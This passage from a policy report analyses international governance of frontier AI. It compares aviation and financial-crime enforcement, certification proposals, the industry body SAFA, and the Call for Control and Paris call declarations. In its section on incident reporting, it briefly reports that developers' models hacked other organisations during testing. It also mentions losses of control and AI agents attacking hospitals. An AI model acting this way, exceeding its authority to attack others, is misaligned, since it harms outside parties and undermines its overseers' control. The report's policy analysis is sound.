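The Australian government would have one body judge compliance and respond to breaches. Under a plan it announced in November 2026, a new regulator would enforce safety duties on frontier AI companies, with technical advice from the national AI Safety Institute (Piper Alderman, *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI*, 2026). The institute might tell the regulator what a model can do, and the regulator would decide whether the company had broken the law and what penalty to seek. Ministers have not yet published a draft law or said which models it would cover.

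Between countries, ways to judge and respond to violations are mostly missing. Canada, France and four other states signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026, along with ten companies including Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies promised to permit some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. But BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that it is unclear how anyone will enforce these promises, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed.

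### Aviation: auditing the regulators

Aviation has a problem similar to AI's, since a plane from an airline that one country supervises badly can crash in another. The Chicago Convention of 1944 created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states. The members elect a Council of governments, which adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote. A standard takes effect unless a majority of all members object. A state that cannot meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

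Each state writes the standards into national law. Its regulator licenses pilots, certifies aircraft and inspects airlines, and can ground a plane or close an airline. ICAO audits the regulators but has no such power over companies. These audits have been compulsory since 1999. The auditors ask a long list of questions about a country's laws, staff, licensing and inspections. If they find that a regulator lets an operator fly below the minimum requirements and that this creates an immediate risk, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern". It warns the other members, and publishes the concern if the country does not resolve it in time.

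Other governments then decide how to respond. The Convention obliges them to recognise a foreign certificate only if it meets ICAO's minimum standards, so a bad audit gives them grounds to refuse the country's airlines. Some also make their own checks. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates foreign regulators, and airlines from a country with a failing rating cannot add flights to the United States.

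Thailand went through the whole process. ICAO audited it in January 2015 and found serious faults in how its regulator certified airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new charter flights by Thai airlines that March, ICAO published its concern in June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai government set up a new regulator, which re-examined the airlines. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, but Thailand did not regain the FAA's top rating until 2025.

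ICAO audits jurisdictions but does not certify them, although Ho and colleagues refer to jurisdictions it has certified. It reports what its auditors found and leaves the consequences to governments, so the auditors do not have to consider what a bad report will do to trade or diplomacy. The drawback is that governments respond unevenly. After its audit of Thailand, Japan acted within about two months and the United States took almost a year. Refusing a few charter flights from Thailand also had little effect on Japan, and a government would find it much harder to turn away American airlines.

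### Financial crime: peer reviews and public lists

The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to combat money laundering, and FATF members later added terrorist financing to its mandate. It has about 40 members, a small secretariat in Paris and no founding treaty. Its 40 Recommendations, which include a duty on banks to identify their customers, are not legally binding. More than 200 jurisdictions have still committed to them, mostly through regional bodies.

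Officials from other countries check whether a country's laws meet the Recommendations, then whether the laws work, for instance whether prosecutors convict launderers and courts confiscate the money. All the members discuss the officials' report and adopt it by consensus. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it does not improve enough, the members agree an action plan with it and put the country on a public "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. They put the worst cases, such as North Korea and Iran, on a "black list" and ask governments to take countermeasures against them.

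Grey-listing carries no formal penalty, but banks ask more questions about payments to and from a listed country, which makes business there slower and more expensive. In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that deter investors. Kida and Paetzold tried to account for these, but the true effect may still be smaller.

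South Africa received a poor evaluation in 2021 and joined the grey list in February 2023 with 22 tasks to complete. It came off the list in October 2025, four years after the evaluation. The pressure worked, but AI developers could release several generations of a model in that time.

Peer review is also gentler on powerful countries. In 2016 the evaluators gave the United States the lowest rating for its rules on identifying the real owners of companies, but its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the list. Even if the members had listed it, banks could hardly have avoided a country whose currency they use for so much of their business.

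### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies these models to AI. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave the supervision of companies to national regulators. For example, an American regulator would supervise a developer in California, and the Organization would check whether that regulator met minimum international standards.

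Trager and colleagues prefer this to the nuclear agency's approach of sending international inspectors to facilities, for two reasons. States with leading developers do not want foreigners near the companies' secrets, and a national regulator can respond quickly when a company breaks a rule. The drawback is that the Organization would rely mostly on governments for information about their own companies. A government that wanted its developers to win a race could tell even a well-staffed regulator with good laws to be lenient.

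The penalty for losing certification would be restricted trade. Certified states would ban imports of goods if anyone in the supply chain had used AI from an uncertified country, and they could also stop exporting advanced chips to that country. Because states normally try to leave the cost of sanctions to others, Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement itself a condition of certification, after some lead time. If Brazil kept buying from an uncertified country, for example, Brazil could lose its own certificate. Governments would then have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

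The proposal is ingenious, but the import ban is its weakest part. An airport can see which airline a plane belongs to, but customs officers could not tell by looking at a car whether its designers had used an uncertified model, so they would need records from every supplier. The ban would also hurt the countries imposing it, especially if the uncertified country were the United States or China, whose AI their own companies use every day. Compulsory enforcement would make this worse, because a government that feared having to cut off a major trading partner might not join.

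Trager and colleagues would let a small group of states start the scheme and admit others later. That would make agreement easier, but a small group could only threaten to shut outsiders out of a small market. They also limit it to civilian AI, because they expect military arms control to be slower and harder to negotiate.

### Making chips depend on regulation

Belfield's paper, written in 2024 and posted in 2025, also starts from certified national regulation, but its sanction is the loss of advanced chip imports under the Secure Chips Agreement.

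National rules would apply to training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a threshold that would rise over time. At first, companies would notify the government of planned runs and describe their security, large data centres and safety tests. Each duty could later become stricter. A notification might become a risk assessment and eventually a request for permission, and a shared test result might become a condition of release. Governments could also stop companies that broke the rules from accumulating large numbers of chips, the same incentive that countries would face under the agreement.

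| Step | Trager and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Minimum rules for national oversight | Safeguards for very large training runs |
| Who supervises companies | National regulators | National regulators |
| Who checks the countries | International AI Organization | International AI Agency, with trial inspections of data centres later |
| Who judges | The Organization grants or withholds a certificate | The Agency grants or withholds a certificate |
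| Sanction | States ban imports that embody uncertified AI and may withhold chips | States withhold the most advanced chips |
| Weakest link | Tracing uncertified AI and refusing the goods | The assumption that computing power stays decisive |

Chips are much easier to control than goods made with AI. Belfield counts only one to three companies at many steps of the chip supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries control. He would start with a unique ID number for each advanced chip and a register of owners, then add random audits.

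The plan depends on the most capable models continuing to need the most computing power. Belfield acknowledges that the case for his institutions would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or could spread training across many sites. A country could then keep up in AI even if it fell behind on chips, so the threat of losing chip imports would no longer deter it.

The sanction also has little force against the United States, which controls the supply. Belfield builds on American export controls, which no other government could easily use against Washington. He also started from an American executive order that required developers to report very large training runs, but President Trump later revoked it, in January 2025.

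Both plans need an agreed standard, which does not yet exist. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds considerable ambiguity about what to standardise, when to do it and who should decide. ICAO's auditors can ask whether a regulator inspects engines because everyone agrees that engines need inspecting. Before scientists agree on which tests a model must pass, AI auditors could begin with similar questions about the regulator, such as whether it has qualified staff, can enter a data centre and receives incident reports.

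### What inspectors can verify

Rule-makers should choose duties whose performance someone can check. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, examines methods of proof and sets out which claims about AI can be checked. The Board is a group of independent scientists who advise the UN, and it is separate from the UN Scientific Panel, which studies what AI can do.

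Hardware is the easiest thing to check because large data centres are physical sites that use a lot of electricity, and one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The Board considers it possible, now or soon, to verify how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training rather than inference (running a finished model for users).

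The Board describes a reporting system for training runs that relies on the companies that rent out computing power. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large training run. The company providing the computers would confirm that the developer had done so before granting access, much as a bank checks a customer's identity. The Board judges this technically feasible but does not address the political obstacles. It also thinks inspectors could verify where training data came from.

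An inspector can confirm that a developer ran the safety tests it promised and took the precautions it declared, but nobody can yet prove what a model will do in situations outside the tests. The Board considers current methods of reading a model's internal workings inadequate for reliably proving anything to another party. Even developers have difficulty verifying many properties of their own models.

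| Subject | What inspectors can verify now or soon | What they cannot yet verify |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Amount, rough location and division between training and inference | Detailed properties of a computation, if rivals do not trust each other's equipment |
| Training | Notice of large runs and the source of the data | What the model has learned from the data |
| Models | Whether the developer followed the agreed tests and precautions | Whether the model will behave safely in all conditions |

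A treaty could therefore require a developer to run certain tests before release and keep the records, and an inspector could confirm that it had done so. The inspector could not check compliance with a duty to release only safe models, even though that duty would sound stronger. Belfield's plan relies heavily on hardware and fits the first row of the table well. Trager and colleagues' plan depends less on the technology, because its auditors would mostly examine laws, staff and decisions.

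Governments may also resist checks that reveal too much. Even the location of a data centre can be sensitive, and a developer will not hand its model to a foreign rival for testing. Confidential computing, which the newest chips already support, is a partial solution. The developer supplies the model and the evaluator supplies secret test questions. Both sides inspect the program that combines them, and each learns only the result. The Board warns that this protection probably would not withstand every state. Rivals could instead jointly build and guard a neutral data centre.

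Experts disagree about whether, and how soon, verification could be built into chips in a form that rival states would trust. The most optimistic told the Board that it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to reach large-scale production, and the most pessimistic called it impossible. Even if the optimists are right, the new chips would need a few more years to replace enough of the old ones. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to begin with declarations, audits and software records that are hard to falsify.

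The Board also recommends protecting whistleblowers. They matter especially for AI because it has no equivalent of the air measurements that exposed illegal CFC-11 production. An employee may be the only independent source on a training run that the company never declared. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers too, but national protection is of little use to someone whose own government ordered the concealment.

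### Help, punishment and stopping the danger

Scholars disagree about why states break treaties. In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes blamed most breaches on unclear rules, a lack of capacity and the time it takes to change a society. They concluded that help and discussion usually work better than penalties. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that many treaties have good compliance records only because they require little more than states would have done anyway. They argued that a treaty requiring real sacrifice needs stronger penalties, because states gain more by cheating on it.

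Both arguments apply to frontier AI, but to different countries. A country with no model testers will fail an audit even if its government wants to pass. Trager and colleagues would let their Organization monitor companies directly for any state that asked, so a poor country could rely on the Organization's inspectors until it had its own. The ozone procedure also offers help, but allows a country's rights to be suspended if necessary.

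The United States and China have the capacity to comply, so if either broke a limit on AI training, it would probably be because its leaders expected an advantage. Teaching their regulators how to enforce the limit would not change that decision. Punishing these two countries would also do the most harm to the countries imposing the punishment. The other parties could threaten to abandon the limit themselves, but carrying out the threat would restart the race that the treaty was meant to prevent. Refusing market access to the company and model involved would be a smaller and more credible penalty, because a state could impose it without cutting off trade with the whole country.

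A dangerous model may also need an immediate response, before anyone has decided who is at fault. Aviation regulators do this well. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the type on 11 March, the European Union on 12 March and the United States on 13 March. None of them needed a ruling from ICAO first. The groundings protected passengers while investigators worked out the cause, and regulators could lift them later.

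Officials in California want a similar power for AI. In November 2026 a group of experts recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and that developers prepare verified plans for carrying it out, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law. A shutdown can stop a service that the developer runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall a model that others have downloaded, so a decision to stop an open-weight model has to come before publication.

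The American regulator was the last of these three to ground the 737 MAX, although it had certified the aircraft and knew it best. It had let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. An authority that depends on a company for expertise may be slow to act against it, and AI regulators will depend on developers at least as much.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Three leading developers have proposed to set the standards for their own industry. The idea began with Demis Hassabis, then head of Google's AI efforts and now chair of Google DeepMind. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, from July 2026, called for an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for FINRA, but the Securities and Exchange Commission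 (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and can overturn its penalties.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States. The testing body would update its tests about every quarter and eventually write its own, so that developers could not train their models to do well on them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis expected most of the money to come from industry, because good testers and computing power are expensive. The board would have an independent majority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

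The White House considered a version under the SEC, but the plan stalled. 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of American reporting, attributes this to public opposition from the heads of Meta and Nvidia. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working together, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

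Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. 李 adds that the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself, because CAISI, the government's testing body, already does some of this work but may lack the resources to do all of it.

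The companies are not known to have published a funding plan, but with no government behind SAFA, they are the obvious funders. They also appear to be choosing its first leaders. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that they approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to be chief executive. Others under discussion included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, and Beth Barnes, the head of METR. These candidates have reputations to protect and might resist pressure from the founders. But nobody has explained who would appoint the board, how long its members would serve or who could dismiss them.

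Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes SAFA's enforcement powers as equally unclear. FINRA can fine a broker or bar it from the industry, and the law requires most brokers to belong to FINRA. But a developer that disliked a decision by SAFA might leave. 李 reports that Meta and many open-weight developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations.

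Even FINRA, which a government agency oversees, has many critics. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to follow the rules. SLCG, a consultancy, found that FINRA applied its new "restricted" label to no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises law firms in securities disputes, so it is not neutral, but it worked from public records.

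Competitors worry instead about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He did not object to rules as such, and Cohere later signed the Paris call. A standard that only the richest companies can afford to meet could keep smaller competitors out, even if the people who write it are sincere.

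The Council on Foreign Relations compares industry-funded evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that sold bonds paid the agencies that rated them. Its experts would have independent institutions do the evaluations. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but none of its money could go to the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The Council also recommends requiring companies to commit both funding and access to their models, including unreleased ones, in a single agreement lasting several years. A company could not then quietly withdraw either after an embarrassing result.

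SAFA would do almost the reverse, because the companies would control the standards first and might leave the testing to others. It could still be useful, because the three companies know more than most governments about how their models fail, and a common format for incident reports would help any future inspector. Kahn reports that Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting voluntarily but wants independent audits and a precise plan for making the system mandatory.

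None of the three companies was known to have confirmed a launch by early December 2026. On 4 December, their executives attended a Buckingham Palace reception for a set of AI principles that King Charles had sponsored. The principles state that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". But The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

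Meanwhile, pressure for public oversight has grown. The Californian experts want the state, rather than the companies, to set the basic standards. Anthropic, one of SAFA's founders, is promoting a bill that would give the Commerce Department and a court the final say. International certification would need public oversight of this kind, because an organisation like the one Trager and colleagues propose would have to check whether the American regulator was doing its job. If the US relied on a private body with no government oversight, there would be no regulator to check.

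## Coordination: who convenes states and connects the other bodies

If an international auditor found that a national regulator was ignoring a dangerous model, someone would have to tell the other governments, call a meeting and keep their responses from conflicting. The ozone treaties give this work to the Secretariat and the Meeting of the Parties. For frontier AI, several groups do some of this work, but no one does the rest.

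### Five tasks

Coordination includes at least five tasks, and a body that does one of them well may be unable to do another.

| Task | Who does it now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | The UN's Global Dialogue for all states; groups such as the G7 for their members | Anyone who can settle which agenda comes first |
| Passing findings to those who can act | The UN Scientific Panel, which reports to the Global Dialogue | An audience with the power to act |
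| Aligning standards | The network of AI security institutes, for test methods | A body that aligns the legal duties of developers |
| Sharing incident reports | No global body | A duty to report and an agreed recipient |
| Convening in an emergency | No AI body; the UN Security Council can meet | An agreed trigger for a meeting |

No global body is responsible for collecting AI incident reports, although two bodies collect some of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission, and the OECD compiles incidents from around the world, mostly from news coverage. Neither gives confidential warnings to governments such as Kenya's or Indonesia's. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta revealed that their models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU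 and other nations in call for control*. No international body was entitled to be told about these incidents before the public.

The Security Council is the nearest thing to an emergency forum. Nine of its 15 members can call a meeting, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. But the United States and China, as permanent members, can each veto any binding measure. Because the Council deals with threats to international peace, its members might spend the first meeting debating whether a software release is such a threat. The Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face.

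### What the Global Dialogue can and cannot do

Governments promised the Global Dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. The General Assembly created it in the same resolution as the Scientific Panel. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* website describes it as a platform where all governments, along with companies, academics and civil society, can discuss cooperation and share what has worked. Like the Panel, the Dialogue does not cover military AI.

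The first session took place in Geneva in July 2026, alongside AI for Good, a yearly UN technology summit. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. The proposed themes included safety, open-source models, access to high-performance computing, and the cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The General Assembly limits each session to two days, so frontier AI could take up only a small part of the programme.

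The Panel published its preliminary report shortly before the session, which left delegations little time to study it. The next session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Panel's first comprehensive report is due the same year. Ministers would get more from that report if they had it several weeks before they met. The Panel's co-chairs can also brief the full General Assembly up to twice a year.

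The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, which does not bind any state. The General Assembly has also asked for consultations among governments to find "common understandings" on priorities, which will feed into a review of the Compact. The Dialogue cannot set a capability threshold, make a developer submit a model for testing, direct money to a country or judge anyone's conduct.

These limits help explain why almost every government could accept it. They also mean that a warning from the Panel goes to a meeting that can only discuss it. The parties to the ozone treaty, by contrast, can change a limit at the same meeting where they hear from their experts. The long gap between sessions is also a problem. The attack on Hugging Face happened in the same month as the Geneva session, and the next regular session was ten months away.

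### Two declarations in seven weeks

Two groups of governments tried to go further that autumn. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, launched the Call for Control on 21 September at the UN in New York. Its full text and first signatories are in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France held a meeting, partly by video, that produced the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the signatories and the first commitments, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports the remaining commitments from the French presidency's communiqué.

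| | Call for Control | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at launch | 20 countries and the European Commission | 6 countries |
| Other signatories | None | 10 companies and 4 civil society organisations |
| What companies should do | Adopt transparent safety protocols, test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access | Publish capabilities and known risks, let independent experts evaluate models and build in ways to interrupt them |
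| What governments should do | Coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give all regions access to trusted evaluation | Clarify liability for large-scale harm and open confidential channels for whistleblowers |
| New institution | Explore a body to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds | Study a mechanism for international cooperation |

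Neither text is binding. The Call's signatories mostly made demands of others, including companies that had not signed and UN members that had not agreed. The Paris signatories made promises about their own conduct, and the companies among them can start keeping them without waiting for a treaty. However, the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026).

#### Counting the signatories

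Newspapers counted the Call's signatories in four different ways. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) gives 22 leaders, which matches the names on the Finnish page. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the 22 leaders represent 20 countries and the Commission. Karadeglija's *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) also gives 20 countries. The Straits Times lists Singapore, the EU and 19 others, which is again 20 countries plus the EU. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 countries and the Commission, probably because she counted Finland twice.

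The confusion over the Paris call is between attending and signing. The leaders of eight countries joined Macron, according to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, but only those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed, which makes six countries with France. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part without signing. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, but the official list does not. Executives from seven companies attended, while ten companies signed.

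All the Paris governments except France had already signed the Call, so the two declarations together cover 21 countries and the Commission. Both remain open to new signatories.

#### What the institution would do

The Call's third demand, a single sentence, describes a powerful body that would combine rule-making, the verification part of compliance, and coordination. *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre compared the body to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The demand doesn't specify who would judge a breach, who would respond or who would pay. It also asks UN members only to "explore" the idea and to build on existing mechanisms, which made it easier for cautious governments to sign.

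Convening states at a threshold is the most original part of the proposal, because states would meet in response to an event instead of on a fixed schedule. The signatories did not specify any thresholds. Governments would have to agree beforehand on the test, the score that triggers a meeting, and who must report the result. A developer would normally be the first to know that its model had crossed a threshold. If it could wait until its next product launch to report this, ministers would meet too late.

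The Paris signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could include test tools and protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). A regulator in a small country could then compare two models without testing either one. But the signatories will probably classify the results most useful to defenders as sensitive, because those results would also be the most useful to attackers. They would therefore also need a confidential channel for sharing them.

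The signatories also promised to strengthen early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control. The communiqué does not name a recipient for the warnings, but the mechanism they agreed to study could receive them.

The duty to follow safety standards also has a weakness. The companies promised to follow standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, these are mainly American authorities, so the strength of the promise depends heavily on the US government, which did not sign it.

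Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to the content, but that voluntary promises would fail, as they had before, without regulators to follow up. Matthias Spielkamp, of the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, criticises the Call in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, arguing that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing existing laws, such as those against hacking, and making developers liable.

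Spielkamp is right that governments should not wait, but a narrow agreement need not take years. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union told its neighbours nothing until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents that September, and it took effect a month later. It obliges a state to report an accident that could affect others, either to them directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. It did not cover how countries should run their reactors, which would have taken much longer to agree. An AI agreement limited to incident reports could be similarly quick if the leading states wanted one.

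### Without Washington and Beijing

The United States and China signed neither declaration. President Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reports. But his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the Paris meeting in November. The United States seems willing to listen, and perhaps to cooperate on particular risks, but not to accept an institution with authority over it.

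American companies partly make up for the absence of their government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI all signed the Paris call, so other governments may get information from them that the US government would not share. But Google, Meta and the Chinese developers did not sign, and the American signatories must still obey American law. SecurityWeek reported that in June 2026 a government directive forced Anthropic to take two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, although the company did not think this was warranted. A government with that power could also order a company to stop sharing test results abroad.

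The episode also shows that when a leading state responds to a risk without consulting other governments, customers in every country can lose a service. SecurityWeek reports that the dispute increased European distrust of American dominance in AI.

A coordinator without the United States and China could still help the remaining countries agree on reporting formats, share testers and warn one another about attacks. Some of its members would have influence over the absent powers. The EU can set conditions for selling models in its market, and the Netherlands, which signed both declarations, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But the coordinator could not promise its members that the leading developers would slow down, or that it would hear about a dangerous model in time. Claiming to represent the world would also give both absent governments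 an easy reason to reject its conclusions.

The United States and China have instead begun to talk to each other. On 20 September, senior American and Chinese officials pledged further talks on AI safety, The Straits Times reports. Five days later, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The Chinese government calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, according to The Express Tribune. Axios reported that the next exchange was due by November.

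This dialogue connects the two governments that could do the most in an emergency, and it needs no treaty, but it depends completely on their relationship. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An incident channel would be least reliable in a similar crisis, when each side might suspect that the other had released an AI agent on purpose.

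It also might not help anyone else. If an American model attacked hospitals in Brazil, a message from Washington to Beijing would not warn the Brazilian government. The two states could agree to pass each warning on to any country at risk, in the way that the nuclear notification convention requires. This would take little effort and would not give another body authority over them.

### OpenAI's proposals

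OpenAI's leaders have proposed both a global agency and a coalition led by the United States. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority. It could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies would first voluntarily adopt some of the rules it was likely to set, and individual countries would then enforce them. The agency would deal only with catastrophic risks, and national governments would decide other questions, such as what a model may say.

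By July 2024, Altman was more interested in American leadership. His Washington Post article, *Who will control the future of AI?*, called for a coalition of like-minded countries, led by the United States, to keep authoritarian governments from dominating AI. He described the nuclear agency as only one possible model for setting norms. Another would link the national AI safety institutes and add an investment fund that countries following "democratic" AI protocols could use to pay for computing power. He also mentioned ICANN, a non-profit that the American government helped to set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses and domain names.

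The coalition would be easier to start, because its members would already agree on much and the United States could offer them technology. But a coalition meant to keep ahead of China would be a poor place to negotiate limits with China. The agency proposed in 2023 would have had to include China to work. Either plan would also benefit OpenAI commercially in some ways, since common standards would spare it from following dozens of different national rules and the fund would create customers for computing power. That is a reason for someone other than OpenAI to choose the standards, though it does not make the proposals wrong.

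OpenAI accepted a looser arrangement than either of these when it signed the Paris call. National authorities would set the standards, and several governments would share the results.

### Choosing a convener

A universal forum has the strongest claim to set a global agenda, because the countries that suffer from a dangerous model may have had no part in developing it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has used his position to connect the separate initiatives. In September he welcomed the Call for Control together with the Panel's brief on loss of control, and encouraged AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the Panel (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). But universal membership does not produce agreement, as the General Assembly committee's divided vote on AI governance showed in November. There is no sign that the same governments would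 agree faster in an emergency.

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, favours a smaller group. Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech* reports that he has urged the United States, China and France to join Canada in ensuring adequate regulation. He has also called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018.

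The Financial Stability Board is a useful model for a coordinator because it connects specialised bodies without replacing them. The G20, a group of the largest economies, created it in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from about two dozen economies, including the United States and China, and the international committees that write financial standards. In 2011 it published a list of 29 banks whose failure could damage the whole financial system. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision designed the method for ranking the banks and set how much extra capital they would need, and national regulators imposed the requirement. The Board's decisions are not legally binding, but it reports publicly on which members have carried them out.

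A version of the Financial Stability Board for AI could bring together the testing institutes, the Scientific Panel and national regulators, and assign each gap to whoever could fill it. It would start at a disadvantage because many governments have no regulator for frontier AI, whereas bank regulators already had legal powers over banks when the Board began. Governments have also not yet had a shock from AI comparable to the financial crisis, which had just cost every Board member dearly.

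Membership would also be hard to settle. Four countries could meet at a few hours' notice, but Carney's four would leave out Britain, which has one of the most experienced testing institutes, and every developing country except China. The G20 is slower but already includes the United States and China. Britain will chair it in 2027, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, Libnanews reports. A G20 agreement would therefore be more likely to cover shared warnings and comparable tests than a single system of supervision.

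Technical agencies can often cooperate when their governments cannot agree on a declaration. The network of AI security institutes includes Britain, France, Japan and the United States, none of which signed the Call for Control. The Paris signatories want the network to make evaluation methods and results easier to compare and more accessible to countries in different regions. Testers who already know one another can also warn each other without waiting for diplomats to approve the wording.

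Politics can still limit who takes part in such a network. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams has connected the cybersecurity teams of governments and companies since 1990. In 2019 it suspended Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, because of American export controls, even though the Forum exists to let rivals share warnings. The AI network does not include China, and it cannot summon ministers or commit their governments to anything.

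The three kinds of convener suit different tasks. The network is the best place to align tests and exchange technical warnings, provided it can find a way to work with Chinese laboratories. A small group that includes the United States and China could meet fastest in an emergency. The Global Dialogue is better suited to hearing from countries outside that group and putting their questions to the Panel. Connecting the three requires a body, possibly a small secretariat, that can receive incident reports at any hour and has standing permission to alert them all. It would not need the power to set standards or punish anyone. Governments have to grant that permission before an incident, because a government whose company caused the problem would be reluctant to grant it afterwards.

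## Separate bodies or a single agency: the argument tested

If the testers, the fund and the judges all worked for one agency, governments would not need a separate secretariat to connect them. The case for keeping them apart rests on four premises:

1. The functions need different members and voting rules.
2. A body that holds two functions may bend one to serve the other.
3. Separate bodies can start work at different times.
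4. If one body fails, or a company or government captures it, the others can carry on.

Each premise faces an objection that favours a single agency. There are also many positions between separate bodies and a single agency. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, treat centralisation as a matter of degree, with trade highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO) and environmental treaties much less so.

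### Members and votes

The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone gave assessment, finance and compliance to bodies with different memberships because scientists should not vote as delegates of their governments, donors want a say over their money, and a state accused of a breach should not judge its own case.

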